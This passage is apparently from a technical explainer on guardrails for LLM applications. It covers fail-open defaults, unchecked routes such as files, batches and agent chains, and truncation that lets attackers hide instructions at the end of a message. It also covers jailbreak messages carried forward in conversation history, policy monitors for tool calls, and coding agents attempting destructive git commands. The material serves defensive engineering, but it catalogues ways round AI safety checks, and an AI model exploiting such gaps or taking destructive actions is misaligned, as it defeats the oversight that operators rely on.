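With speculative generation, the library discards a reply whenever the check blocks the request, even by mistake. NVIDIA gives the example of an application where 2 per cent of requests are unsafe, so the library discards 2 per cent of replies. But if the guard wrongly blocked 9 per cent of safe requests, the library would discard about one reply in ten even if violations were rare. NVIDIA's documentation from May 2026 labelled the feature experimental and limited it to requests without streaming. If a developer requests a stream, the library issues a warning and runs the check before generating the reply.

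### Agents and tools outside the checks

In the Agents SDK, developers attach input and output checks to individual agents, but input checks run only for the first agent in a chain and output checks only for the agent that produces the final output, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* as of November 2026.

Suppose the shop has a reception agent that reads each message and hands refund requests to a refunds agent. The developer attaches an input check for fraud to the refunds agent and an output check for card numbers to the reception agent. When a customer asks for a refund, neither check runs, because the refunds agent isn't first and the reception agent isn't last. Swapping the two checks fixes this conversation, but the reception agent may also answer some questions itself, so the developer needs the output check on every agent that might finish a conversation.

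Tool checks run on every call to the function tools they are attached to, including calls by agents in the middle of a chain. But they don't apply to tools that OpenAI hosts, or to the SDK's built-in tools for controlling a computer, running shell commands and editing files. Those built-in tools can do more damage than most functions developers would write. According to the May 2026 edition of OpenAI's guide, handoffs between agents also bypass tool checks, and an agent used as a tool has no direct option for them.

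These limits change between releases. According to Arcjet, which sells a competing product, developers can now also attach tool checks to tools from local servers that use MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting models to external tools. The checks still do not cover hosted MCP tools.

### Files and other content a gateway doesn't check

AISIX runs no checks on files uploaded or downloaded through its file routes, whatever the developer has configured. If a customer sends the shop a receipt as an attachment and the application uploads it through these routes, text that a filter would block in a chat message gets through in the file.

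API7 also warns that AISIX's telemetry doesn't reveal this gap. The usage record for a file operation has empty guardrail fields and no marker showing that checks don't cover the route. Setting a check to fail closed, which blocks content when the check can't run, doesn't help because the gateway never calls the check on these routes. API7 advises screening files before they reach the gateway.

Prompts in batch jobs may also go unchecked. AISIX checks the request that starts a batch job, but in OpenAI's batch format that request only refers to an uploaded file containing the prompts, so the check wouldn't cover them.

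AISIX also relays the binary data in live voice sessions without checking it. It doesn't check the reasoning that a model generates before its answer, although it used to do so incidentally on three kinds of route. If the shop displays that reasoning to customers, a forbidden phrase that appears only there can reach them. Even when the gateway holds back a streamed reply, it passes on valid JSON events unchecked if it doesn't recognise their type. API7 therefore tells developers not to treat a held-back reply as proof that the gateway inspected every byte.

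The scope of a check can also shrink without anyone editing the check. In AISIX, developers attach each check to a target, such as a model, a team or the whole environment. If they attach it to one model and later put that model in a group, requests addressed to the group skip the check. A check on all models whose names begin with `openai/` covers `openai/gpt-4o` until someone adds that model as a separate entry. If someone deletes the only model a check is attached to, the check no longer runs. AISIX treats this as a valid configuration, though its dashboard displays "Not attached" and the gateway logs one warning.

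### Long inputs and old messages

A check may receive only part of a text. Many small classifiers accept at most 512 tokens, far fewer than current language models do. If the surrounding code cuts longer texts to fit, the classifier examines only the beginning of a long message while the model reads all of it, so an attacker can hide an instruction at the end. Developers can test for this by placing a known violation in the last line of a very long message.

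Splitting the text into segments and checking each one ensures that all of it is checked, but it also increases false blocks. A 10,000-token document makes 20 segments of 500 tokens. If the classifier wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless segments, independently of one another, it will flag about a third of harmless documents of that length.

For checks that let developers set the size limit, the AISIX gateway holds up to 262,144 bytes of a streamed reply by default and blocks anything longer. A developer can choose to release longer replies instead, in which case the gateway sends the text unchecked and doesn't record this as a bypass.

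A blocked message can also reach the model on a later turn. A language model doesn't store earlier turns, so the application normally sends the conversation so far with every request. OpenAI warns that if the application adds a customer's message to this history before the check runs, a blocked message stays there and goes to the model on every later turn. A customer whose jailbreak attempt was blocked could then write "please continue", and the model would receive both messages. OpenAI recommends adding messages to the history only after they pass the check.

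By default, AISIX checks the whole history each time, which would catch the old message. But one match then blocks every later request in the conversation, even when the new message is harmless. The alternative setting checks only what follows the assistant's last message, and still forwards the rest of the history to the model. If an application records a stock apology after a block, the apology counts as an assistant message, so the blocked message above it goes to the model unchecked on the next turn.

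### Library or gateway

Several of these gaps depend on where the checks run. A library inside the application can check retrieved documents, tool arguments and the results of local functions, which may never cross a network. But if a developer writes a script with the ordinary OpenAI client instead of the guarded one, nothing checks that script's calls. OpenAI describes distributing a central policy as an installable package, which keeps the rules consistent across applications, but each team still has to install the package and route its calls through it.

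A gateway can cover many applications without changes to their code. For example, Etikala (2026) uses NeMo Guardrails as a proxy that inspects an agent's requests in *Add NeMo Guardrails to a LangGraph agent on OpenShift AI*. Coverage is complete only if applications have no other route to the model, so the shop should keep the provider's access keys on the gateway and block direct connections. A gateway also can't check what doesn't pass through it. If the refund tool is a function inside the shop's application, the gateway may inspect the model's request for a refund but not the payment the function makes.

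A shop with several applications could use the gateway to apply rules that hold everywhere, such as the ban on card numbers, and the library to check what is visible only inside the application. For actions such as refunds, OpenAI recommends putting validation next to the tool that performs them, where it runs no matter which agent calls the tool.

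## Checks that fail to run or fire without effect

A check can receive the right text on time and still fail to return a verdict, or it can report a violation that the surrounding software ignores.

A check that returns no verdict fails open if the library lets the content through, and fails closed if the library blocks it.

### Defaults when a check can't run

OpenAI Guardrails fails open by default, meaning that a request continues when a check can't run. OpenAI calls this "fail-safe". Its documentation from February 2026 gives the example of a check configured with an invalid model name. The check can't run, but the library returns `tripwire_triggered=False`, as it does for harmless text. To get an exception instead, developers must set `raise_guardrail_errors=True`. They must also handle that exception, because the error handler in OpenAI's example catches only violations. The guardrail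 library from Mend, a software security company, has the same default and setting.

NeMo Guardrails has no single default for what happens when a check fails to run. According to NVIDIA's *AI Runtime Security FAQ*, the behavior depends on the engine, flow, action and provider, and developers who write their own checks have to define it themselves. The connection to F5's service, which NVIDIA added in version 0.24.0, lets developers choose whether to fail open or fail closed. NVIDIA's *Cisco AI Defense Integration* describes a similar choice for network errors and malformed replies, but a missing key or server address always blocks the content.

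Before version 0.24.0, some checks in NeMo Guardrails failed open by mistake. If the library couldn't parse a content-safety model's reply, it treated the check as passed. The endpoint that runs checks without generating an answer also returned a pass if the checks a developer requested couldn't run on the messages supplied. NVIDIA lists fixes for both faults.

A parsing problem can also block harmless text. NVIDIA warns in its troubleshooting guide for version 0.25 that the library may treat an empty or truncated verdict as "unsafe". If a developer sets the safety model's token limit too low, the library may therefore block harmless requests even though every server is running.

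In LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, the default depends on which service does the checking. The table compares OpenAI's default with those in LiteLLM's *[BETA] Generic Guardrail API*, *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* and *PANW Prisma AIRS*, all from late 2026. The last row covers checks that Fiddler, an AI monitoring company, runs on its own servers.

| Checks | Setting | Default | If a check can't run |
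|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Guardrails | `raise_guardrail_errors` | `False` | Request continues |
| LiteLLM, generic connection | `fail_on_error` | `true` | Gateway blocks request |
| LiteLLM with Gray Swan | `fail_open` | `true` | Request continues |
| LiteLLM with Palo Alto Networks | `fallback_on_error` | `block` | Gateway blocks request |
| Fiddler's own checks | `failure_mode` | `open` | Request continues |

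A developer who copies `true` from one LiteLLM setting to another may get the opposite policy. Fiddler warns that LiteLLM versions before 1.91.0 accept `fail_on_error` but silently ignore it.

Fiddler connects through LiteLLM's generic interface, so both products' failure policies apply to each request. LiteLLM blocks the request if it can't reach Fiddler, but if a classifier times out inside Fiddler, Fiddler lets the text through by default, and LiteLLM presumably receives an ordinary pass. A developer who had read only LiteLLM's documentation would think that either failure blocked the request.

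Libraries also differ in what they count as an execution failure. Gray Swan returns a violation score between 0 and 1. LiteLLM counts the check as an execution failure if the score is missing, out of range or not a number, or if the reply contains an error flag, whatever the score. With the default setting, a request that Gray Swan scored 0.95 would therefore go through if the same reply contained an error flag.

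### What failing open costs

In the earlier shop example, the guard catches 425 of the 500 violations among 100,000 daily requests when it is running. If it is available 99.9 per cent of the time and fails open, outages let through 0.1 per cent of the 425, or about 0.4 extra violations a day. The guard already misses 75 a day by misjudging them, so the outages hardly seem to matter.

Failing closed would block about 100 requests a day, of which 99.5 would be good, or 199 good requests for each violation stopped. On these figures, failing closed is worthwhile only if a violation does more than 199 times as much harm as a false block. This is the same comparison as for choosing a threshold, except that without a verdict, the probability of a violation is just its share of all requests. If one reply in 200 contained a card number, and leaking it did 19 times as much harm as blocking a good reply,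 the shop would do better to let replies through during an outage.

But the calculation assumes that outages happen at random. These are the extra violations that failing open would let through in a year under other assumptions:

| Cause of the failures | Extra violations in a year |
|---|---|
| Random outages, 0.1 per cent of the time | 155 |
| The same outages, all during sales with five times the usual traffic | 780 |
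| One day with a wrong setting that stops the check from running | 425 |
| Attackers who can make the check fail for a tenth of violations | 15,500 |

A guard that is available 99.9 per cent of the time can still be down for nearly nine hours a year. Those hours may well fall when traffic is heaviest, because heavy traffic can itself overload a guard. NeMo Guardrails limits how many requests its IORails engine accepts at once, and since version 0.24.1 its server has returned an overload response when the engine rejects a request. If the share of violations also rose tenfold during the sales, perhaps because fraudsters prefer busy days, the number of violations would rise from 780 to 7,800.

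Attackers may be able to cause failures on purpose. A very long message might make a judge exceed its time limit, which is 30 seconds by default for Gray Swan and 10 for Palo Alto Networks. A message might also cause a model judge to produce output that the library can't read. A guard could therefore be available 99.9 per cent of the time for ordinary customers but fail whenever an attacker sends a message.

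### Wrong settings

An outage usually ends without any action by the shop, but a wrong setting can disable a check until somebody corrects it. If the wrong setting is an invalid model name, which is OpenAI's example, a check that fails open lets through as many extra violations in one day as random outages would in 1,000 days.

There is good reason to treat configuration errors differently from outages. Both the Cisco integration in NeMo Guardrails and the Palo Alto Networks integration in LiteLLM block content after a configuration error, even if the developer has chosen to fail open. This usually causes little disruption, because such errors tend to appear when the developer first deploys the configuration and can fix them immediately.

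Libraries can also reject wrong settings before any request arrives. According to NVIDIA, NeMo Guardrails has, since version 0.21.0, raised an error at startup if a jailbreak check has an invalid threshold or a malformed server address. Since version 1.111.0, LiteLLM has refused to save an unknown check name for a team or an access key. But it validates only newly added names, so a team's settings can still include the name of a deleted check.

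A configuration can be valid and still include parts that never run. In its guide for version 0.25, NVIDIA describes a warning that appears when the IORails engine ignores a configuration's conversation scripts, custom refusal message or `config.py` file of Python code. If the shop puts its refund rules in a conversation script, this engine never tries to run them, so the rules have no effect and no failure policy applies. The developer can select the older LLMRails engine, which uses the whole configuration, but NVIDIA deprecated it in version 0.25.0 and plans to remove it no earlier than 0.27.0.

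### Choosing a policy for each rule

The best argument for failing open is that failing closed turns every guard outage into an application outage. If the shop uses five independent services, each available 99.9 per cent of the time, at least one is down for about 0.5 per cent of requests, so failing closed would block about 500 requests a day. In some applications, giving no answer can be worse than giving an unchecked one, such as when somebody asks a medical assistant how to treat a burn. The model's own training also still protects users while the guard is down.

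Failing closed is better when someone may be trying to break the check, or when nobody can undo the action. If a message causes only its own check to fail, blocking that message doesn't affect ordinary customers. Failing closed also makes a broken check easier to notice, because customers complain when a shop stops answering but not when a fraudulent refund goes through. However, it lets attackers who can overload a shared guard take the whole shop offline.

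LiteLLM's generic connection fails closed by default because a guardrail is usually a security control. LiteLLM advises developers to change this only if availability matters more to them than security. They can also make a narrower exception by setting `unreachable_fallback` to `fail_open`, which lets requests through if the guard times out, can't be reached or returns one of three server errors, but still blocks them if the guard's reply is malformed. This setting protects the shop against text that makes a judge return a malformed reply, but not against text that makes it time out.

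The shop can set a different policy for each rule. A refund check should fail closed, because the shop may not get the money back, and the application can hold the refund for a member of staff instead of refusing it. A check on tone can fail open. The check for card numbers can fail closed with little disruption if it is a pattern check inside the application, because it doesn't depend on a server that might be down. A jailbreak check on incoming messages could be allowed to fail open if the checks on refunds and card numbers fail closed.

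Developers need a toolkit that lets them set the policy separately for each rule. OpenAI's setting applies to every check that a client runs. TrueFoundry's *AI Gateway Guardrails Overview* describes three strategies that developers can assign to individual checks:

- "Enforce" blocks a request if the check finds a violation or can't run.
- "Enforce But Ignore On Error" blocks violations but lets the request through if the check can't run.
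- "Audit" lets everything through and logs violations.

TrueFoundry recommends starting with Audit, moving to Enforce But Ignore On Error once the results look right, and using Enforce for strict compliance. This is sensible for a classifier whose false-block rate on the shop's traffic is still unknown, but less so for a refund cap, where the check compares two numbers and a trial period would only allow excessive refunds.

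Retrying a check or using a second guard can reduce the number of requests to which either policy applies. LiteLLM's *Policy Flow Builder* shows how to run the same check again or switch to a different one. If two guards are each available 99.9 per cent of the time and fail independently, both are down for one request in a million, or one every ten days at the shop. Two guards in the same data centre would fail together more often.

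Retries make customers wait longer. In LiteLLM's generic connection, each attempt gets the full time limit, so a five-second limit with one retry can add up to a ten-second wait. Retries should happen only after execution failures, because rerunning a judge after it finds a violation would give the message another chance to pass.

### Guardrails AI's default action

A check can find a violation and record it without acting on it. According to Guardrails AI's *Use on_fail actions*, this is the library's default, because it uses the `noop` action for any validator if the developer doesn't choose another. The guide shows the method for installing validators used before version 0.11.0, so the default may differ in newer versions.

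The guide's example tests a sentence containing the name John Doe and an email address. The validator detects the personal data, so the result has `validation_passed` set to `False`, but the `validated_output` field still contains the original sentence. An application that reads only that field will send the name and email address to the customer, and the field's name suggests that the text is safe to send.

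Recording violations without blocking them is a useful way to try out a check. TrueFoundry's Audit strategy and LiteLLM's `logging_only` mode do this, but developers have to select them. NeMo Guardrails has no single setting for it. In Guardrails AI, if a developer leaves out one argument, the check records violations but doesn't block them.

OpenAI Guardrails has the stricter default. According to OpenAI's *Tripwires*, a violation raises an exception unless the developer sets `suppress_tripwire=True`. With that setting, the application receives the model's response together with the check results, and the response goes through unless the developer writes code to stop it.

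The other actions in Guardrails AI protect to different degrees. Guardrails AI illustrates them by applying a simple validator, which searches for two rude words, to the reply "damn you!".

| Action | Result | What the developer can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| `noop` | "damn you!" | The history records the failure |
| `exception` | An error | The program stops unless other code handles the error |
| `refrain` | Nothing | The library withholds the whole reply |
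| `filter` | Nothing | The library withholds the faulty field but returns the others |
| `fix` | "you!" | The validator's repair has replaced the text |
| `fix_reask` | "you!" | The repaired text has passed the check |
| `reask` | A new answer | The model has had another chance |
| Custom function | Whatever the function returns | Only what the developer's code ensures |

When a failed check raises an exception, the library doesn't return the model's reply, but the error message may contain it. In Guardrails AI's example, the error message for the personal-data check quotes the entire sentence, including the name and the email address. An application that shows error messages to customers, or writes them to an ordinary log, would leak the data that the check found.

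A repaired output can still violate the constraint. The validator in the example deletes every "damn" it finds. If the model writes "dadamnmn", deleting the middle four letters leaves "damn". The `fix` action would return that word, but `fix_reask` would catch it because it runs the check again. Not every validator includes a repair, so developers should confirm that theirs does before choosing either action.

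A repaired value can also follow the rule and still be wrong. If the model requests a refund of 5,000 euros and the validator reduces it to the maximum of 100, the payment system receives a valid request for an amount that nobody chose. Withholding the amount with `filter` is safer only if the payment system rejects requests without an amount.

In the example for `reask`, the user asks the model to make up a person and an email address, and the validator flags the answer. The second answer has placeholders instead of a name and address. It passes, but the user doesn't get what they asked for, even though the rejected answer described someone who doesn't exist. The library enforced the rule here only because the second answer happened to pass.

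Custom functions can undo the check. One function in Guardrails AI's guide returns the original sentence with a list of the reasons it failed, and the library puts both in `validated_output`. This helps with debugging, but in the shop it would send the customer the personal data and the list of reasons.

### Verdicts lost in NeMo Guardrails

Even if the developer chooses a blocking action, a defect in the library can prevent it from taking effect. NVIDIA's release notes record several such defects in NeMo Guardrails.

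One bug affected the self-check on outputs, in which a language model judges the reply. The script for this check contains a `stop` instruction that ends processing after a violation. According to NVIDIA, versions of the library before 0.14.0 didn't execute this instruction if developers had set the library to report violations as exceptions instead of sending a refusal. NVIDIA doesn't describe what users received, but without the instruction, later steps could run as if the reply had passed.

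NVIDIA also reports a fix for checks that run in parallel, a feature it introduced in version 0.15.0. According to its announcement of version 0.18.0, the library now sets the stop flag correctly for violations and exceptions in parallel mode. Before the fix, a check that worked in sequence might have stopped working when a developer switched to parallel checks for speed.

Version 0.21.0 of NeMo Guardrails fixed two problems in code that connects the library to other software. The first was in the component that runs checks around an agent's model calls. If a check altered a message, for example by masking a card number, the component silently dropped content. NVIDIA doesn't specify whether the component dropped the altered version and passed on the original, or dropped the message entirely. The component now replaces the original message with the altered version.

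The second problem was in the connection to Guardrails AI. NeMo's scripts looked for a result field called "valid", but the connection didn't supply one. Depending on how a script handled the missing field, it might have blocked everything, blocked nothing or stopped with an error, even if the validators were working perfectly.

LiteLLM handles one such mismatch more cautiously on its route for OpenAI's Responses interface. If an outside service returns rewritten texts that don't match the pieces LiteLLM sent, LiteLLM can't match each one to its original place. It rejects the request with an error naming the guardrail, so the unmasked text doesn't reach the model.

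In version 0.24.0, NVIDIA removed one source of ambiguity from NeMo Guardrails. Previously, a check could return a number or a true-or-false value, which the library converted into a decision. Explicit decisions have replaced this conversion, and the setting for it now raises an error. A developer who upgrades with an outdated check that uses the setting will therefore find out before relying on the check.

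NVIDIA's release notes show that the effect of a check's verdict can depend on settings unrelated to the check's accuracy. For instance, a developer who tested the self-check with exceptions turned off wouldn't have found the missing stop. To catch such defects, a test has to send a known violation through the whole application with production settings and check what the customer receives. The notes list the defects that NVIDIA found and fixed, but not how many requests each one affected, and they aren't evidence that NeMo Guardrails is less reliable than libraries whose developers publish less detail.

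## Constraints on an agent's tool calls

Rules about tool calls are easier to check than rules about text because a shop can list every function that pays out money, but not every sentence that amounts to legal advice. To pay a refund, for example, an agent has to call the refund function. That call has a name and arguments with fixed types, so a program can test whether the amount is above 100 without interpreting any text. The application can also refuse the call before executing it. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) recommends enforcing rules at this point because all of an agent's effects on the outside world go through tool calls.

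The advantage is smaller when an argument is text or code. A program can compare an email's recipient with a list, but the body is prose. A command-line tool takes a whole program as its argument.

### A rule about refunds

Schema validation can establish that a refund amount is a number, but whether the shop should pay may depend on what happened earlier. Suppose the shop replaces its fixed cap with this policy: no refund above 100 euros before the shop has confirmed the customer's identity. To enforce it, a monitor keeps a history of completed calls and applies this rule to each new request:

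`refund(order, amount)` may run only if the amount is at most 100 or the history contains a successful `confirm_identity` call for the customer who placed the order.

Customer 77 placed order 48213 and wants 140 euros back. In the two sequences below, the agent requests the same two calls in a different order.

| Step | Permitted sequence | Forbidden sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `confirm_identity(77)` succeeds and enters the history | `refund(48213, 140)` is above 100 and the history has no confirmation, so the monitor denies it |
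| 2 | `refund(48213, 140)` is above 100 but the history has a confirmation, so the monitor allows it | `confirm_identity(77)` succeeds, but only a new refund request can benefit from it |

A confirmation after the payment wouldn't repair the violation, so the rule is a safety property, which a monitor can enforce by blocking.

The monitor must take the confirmation from the application's own records, because anyone can type "identity confirmed" into a message. The rule would still allow two refunds of 80 euros on the same order without an identity check, so it would also have to test the total refunded so far.

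### AgentSpec and Progent

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing rules of this kind. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send 100 dollars to Bob. The trigger is any money transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the family, and the enforcement is to ask the user before going ahead. A rule can also stop the agent, run a different action, or have the model reconsider.

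Each check is a Python function that can read the history, so the shop could write the refund rule with one function that tests the amount and another that looks for a confirmation. If no rule's conditions hold, the action goes ahead, so AgentSpec protects only against dangers that its rule writers anticipated.

With hand-written AgentSpec rules, a simulated household robot carried out no hazardous tasks in any of ten categories, and the share of safe tasks it completed fell only from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. But Wang, Poskitt and Sun developed their rules from descriptions of the risks in the test. The household-robot benchmark described earlier used different attacks, and AgentSpec let most of them through, so rules written for known hazards evidently don't always work against other ones.

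Progent has the opposite default and blocks any call that no rule allows. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool when the arguments meet certain conditions, such as "allow messages to Alice". Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it. When Progent blocks a call, it normally returns an error message so that the agent can try something else.

Progent's rules can't refer to earlier calls, but the policy itself changes as the agent works. A language model writes a policy for the user's task and proposes updates when tools return new information. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, then tests whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one didn't. Progent applies the update automatically if it allows no new calls. Otherwise, the update needs approval, which a developer can leave to a person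 or automate.

The shop could start with a policy that allows refunds up to 100 euros and raise the limit after `confirm_identity` succeeds. Raising the limit is an expansion, so whether refunds above 100 euros wait for the identity check depends on the approver. If the approver accepts everything, a planted instruction could lead the language model to propose the higher limit before the check succeeds.

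Shi and colleagues tested Progent with every expansion of the agent's permissions approved automatically, to simulate a careless user. GPT-4o both ran the agent and wrote the policies. On AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. Because every expansion was approved, this result depends on how rarely GPT-4o proposed a harmful one. The solver guarantees that permissions never grow without approval, but this adds protection only if the approver sometimes refuses.

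### What LeanGuard proves

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, wrote their policies in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs about programs. A policy has three types of rule:

- A permit marks a call as one the agent may make.
- A requirement states a condition that must also hold.
- A forbid blocks a call outright.

LeanGuard allows a call only if at least one permit covers it, every applicable requirement holds, no forbid applies, and it can evaluate all of these without an error. Missing data counts as an error. This matters for a requirement such as "the order is not already refunded", which a program without this rule might treat as true if the refund field were absent.

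Rules can refer to the past with three operators. ONCE means that something happened earlier, PREVIOUS means that it was true at the preceding relevant event, and SINCE means that a condition has held continuously since some event. A developer can limit each operator to a period of time or to events about the same customer or order. The shop's policy becomes a permit for `refund` which requires either that the amount is at most 100 or that the identity check succeeded earlier for this customer, which the rule expresses with ONCE.

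Sankar and colleagues defined what every possible policy means in temporal logic, a mathematical language for statements about the order of events. They then proved that LeanGuard's policy evaluator agrees with this definition for every history, so any call LeanGuard allows satisfies the policy as written. Several of the constrained decoding engines described earlier lacked this property because they accepted schemas but ignored some of their rules.

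The proof doesn't establish that the policy is right. If the developer types 1,000 instead of 100, LeanGuard will enforce a limit of 1,000. The protection depends on the application reporting the facts correctly and sending every consequential call through LeanGuard. The proof also doesn't cover the step that turns a conversation into a record of the customer's agreement. In the experiments, a language model simulated the customer's confirmation screen, and it sometimes produced incorrect approvals.

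### LeanGuard on customer-service tasks

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers and must follow a written policy. They used 278 tasks (114 in retail, 50 for an airline and 114 in telecoms). Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, attempted each task once under each condition, for a total of 1,390 episodes per condition. The policies consisted of 45 rules for 43 tools.

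LeanGuard ran in two versions. One returned only a notice that a call had not run, and the other also returned the rule the call broke and a hint such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". For comparison, Sankar and colleagues tested Progent, with Qwen3.8-27B as its language model, and ToolSafe, which checks individual tool calls and returns feedback to the agent.

| Guard | Episodes with an executed violation | Tasks completed |
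|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 72.7% |
| ToolSafe | 1.6% | 71.6% |
| Progent | 2.6% | 66.9% |
| LeanGuard, bare denial | 0.0% | 68.9% |
| LeanGuard, with feedback | 0.0% | 70.9% |

A violation here is a call that changed something and broke LeanGuard's own rules, so LeanGuard scores zero in the table by construction. Neither of the other two guards, ToolSafe and Progent, changed the violation rate by more than chance could explain. Most of the violating calls, 24 of 28 under ToolSafe and 36 of 41 under Progent, broke rules that depend on the order of events or the current state, for example by acting on a phone line before identifying the customer. This is unsurprising for Progent, whose rules can't refer to earlier calls. The test doesn't show how well Progent would have done if people had written its policies by hand, as Sankar and colleagues partly did for LeanGuard.

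Violations were rare even without a guard. Sankar and colleagues found them in 28 episodes, but there may have been more because they couldn't check afterwards whether customers had consented. When LeanGuard responded with a bare denial, it prevented these violations, but the agents completed about 53 fewer tasks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a violation does. A wrongly paid refund may do much more harm than an unfinished conversation.

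Almost all of the loss was in retail:

| Domain | No guard | Bare denial | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| Airline | 68.8% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Telecoms | 73.3% | 73.0% | 75.8% |

Part of the reason may be a retail rule that lets an agent modify each order only once. The rule is stricter than the benchmark's own policy and stopped 158 calls across the two versions of LeanGuard. The retail loss also appeared in a larger test of one model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 100 tasks with four attempts each. Its retail success rate fell from 86.9 to 75 per cent, even with feedback.

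Averaged over all domains, the loss with feedback was 1.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Feedback helped agents correct themselves. Blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and the share of denied actions that agents later completed by meeting the missing requirement rose from 5.5 to 9.1 per cent. The policy never allowed many of the other actions, so a higher share wouldn't always be better.

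LeanGuard can also search for a small change to a denied call's arguments that would make the call acceptable, and prove that the policy allows the result. It found such a change for 88 of the 252 denials caused by argument values, and the change was usually to send a refund to the original payment method. The search ran only after the experiment, so nobody knows yet whether agents would complete more tasks with it.

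On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct prompt injection from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent. But Sankar and colleagues gave the agents read-only access to data, and the success rate on harmless tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent because many of those tasks required changing data. In telecoms, where few tasks required changes, the success rate on harmless tasks stayed at 75 per cent, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 per cent.

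LeanGuard allowed no call that changed anything in any of the 289 DTap attacks that still succeeded. The harm was in the text of the reply, such as a false bill amount or a request for card details under a pretext. The shop therefore still needs to check what the assistant writes, however strict its tool rules are.

### Translating a written policy into rules

Somebody has to turn the shop's written policy into a formal one, and the refund policy leaves several questions open. Confirming a customer's identity might require a password, a texted code or the right postcode, and the confirmation might last for one conversation or for a month. The limit of 100 euros might apply to each refund, each order or each customer. A person would ask a colleague about an unclear case, but whoever writes the formal rule has to settle these questions in advance.

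*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises this problem for an earlier version of Progent, whose guarantees depended heavily on correct and complete hand-written policies. That version included tools to check a policy's types and find overlapping conditions, but writing policies was still error-prone.

Language models can write the rules, but their rules can miss hazards. Wang, Poskitt and Sun gave OpenAI's o1 model descriptions of the agents and, in two of three domains, examples of risky behavior. For household robots, the resulting rules had a precision of 95.6 per cent but caught only 71 per cent of the hazards. For self-driving cars, they prevented the agent from breaking the law in five of eight scenarios, while hand-written rules did so in all eight. Because AgentSpec allows anything that no rule covers, it would let the agent take the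 hazardous actions that o1's rules missed.

Sankar and colleagues used a language model to draft their policies and corrected the drafts by hand. They formalised only the parts of the benchmark's policies that a check on tool calls can enforce. To look for violations of the rest, they had Qwen3.8-27B read the episodes and judge whether any executed call broke the original written policy. It flagged 9.7 per cent of episodes run without a guard and 6.5 per cent of those run under LeanGuard with feedback, even though LeanGuard had allowed every executed call in those runs.

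Some of those flags were mistakes. For example, the judge flagged 18 calls that switched on roaming because it lacked the system's record that the customer was abroad. Other flags identified requirements missing from the formal policy, such as a limit on the total data a customer could add. The true rate of violations of the human-written policy under LeanGuard was therefore probably above zero, but this judge is too unreliable to estimate it well.

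### A command filter that was too broad and too narrow

Rules are harder to write for tools that accept code. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) studied six weeks of coding agents working on his own repository of notes and scripts. Before each command ran, a filter compared its text with patterns for destructive commands such as `git reset --hard`, which discards changes the user hasn't saved to the project's history.

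The filter compared strings without working out what a command would do. It blocked a harmless documentation edit because the text of the command quoted a forbidden one, and the same mistake happened again weeks later. It also missed a variant of the real command, because the pattern expected the word "reset" directly after "git". These examples show both errors:

| Command | What it does | Filter's verdict |
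|---|---|---|
| `git reset --hard` | Discards unsaved changes | Blocks it |
| `git commit -m "Never run git reset --hard"` | Saves work with a note | Blocks it |
| `git -C notes reset --hard` | Discards unsaved changes in the folder "notes" | Allows it |

Loosening the pattern to catch the variant would make it match more harmless text. A better check would split the command into the program, its options and its arguments, as the computer does when it runs the command. It could then recognise `reset --hard` with any options in between and ignore the same words inside a quoted message. But a check that parses only the command itself would miss a forbidden command inside a script that the command starts.

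The filter was still useful. In the 74 sessions that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi analysed, it blocked 13 of 19 commands that would delete folders and their contents, and all four attempts to overwrite the project's shared history. The logs cover one person's repository, so they don't show how often such filters fail elsewhere.

LeanGuard blocks any call whose effect it can't determine. On DTap, this stopped 2,728 general shell commands, some of which were presumably harmless. The shop can avoid the problem by not giving its agent a command line. A tool called `restore_file` that takes only a file name is much easier to constrain than one that runs any command.

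### When the facts change after the check

Suppose the monitor finds no refund for order 48213 and allows the call. Half a second later, before the payment goes through, a staff member refunds the same order by hand. The monitor's result was correct when it ran, but the customer gets the money twice.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested ways to prevent this with 16 operations on a PostgreSQL database, such as deleting a file or granting somebody access. While an operation was pending, another program changed the data. Some of these changes made the operation unsafe, for instance by withdrawing an approval. Others were harmless, such as an update to an audit record. These are the results when the change happened at the worst possible moment:

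| When and what the system checks | Unsafe writes, of all attempts | Harmless changes that caused a block |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.5% | 0% |
| The conditions, in a separate step before the write | 45.5% | 0% |
| The record's version number, as part of the write | 0% | 80% |
| The conditions, as part of the write | 0% | 0% |

A separate check gave no protection here because Zheng and colleagues timed every change to fall between the check and the write. When changes came at random times, up to 66 per cent of unchecked writes were unsafe, but a separate check just before the write reduced this to at most 0.2 per cent. A short gap therefore rarely causes trouble by accident, but a shop that makes thousands of payments a day, or has customers who try to exploit the gap, may still want to close it.

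To close it, the shop can make the database test the condition and record the refund in a single step:

`UPDATE orders SET refunded = true WHERE id = 48213 AND refunded = false`

If a colleague has already refunded the order, this command changes nothing, and the application doesn't send the payment. As a related safeguard, LeanGuard records each allowed call before the tool runs, so a call permitted only once can't run again while its outcome is unknown.

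Checking the version number is simpler because the developer doesn't have to list the conditions. The database gives each record a number that increases with every change, and the write fails if the number has changed since the agent read it. But this blocks the refund even if a colleague has only added a note to the order.

The version number must come from the application's own record of what the agent read. When Zheng and colleagues used the number the model supplied, 4.9 per cent of attempts led to unsafe writes. In 43.7 per cent of its proposals, Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, gave a different number from the one it had seen. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the version after an unsafe change, so the write went through.

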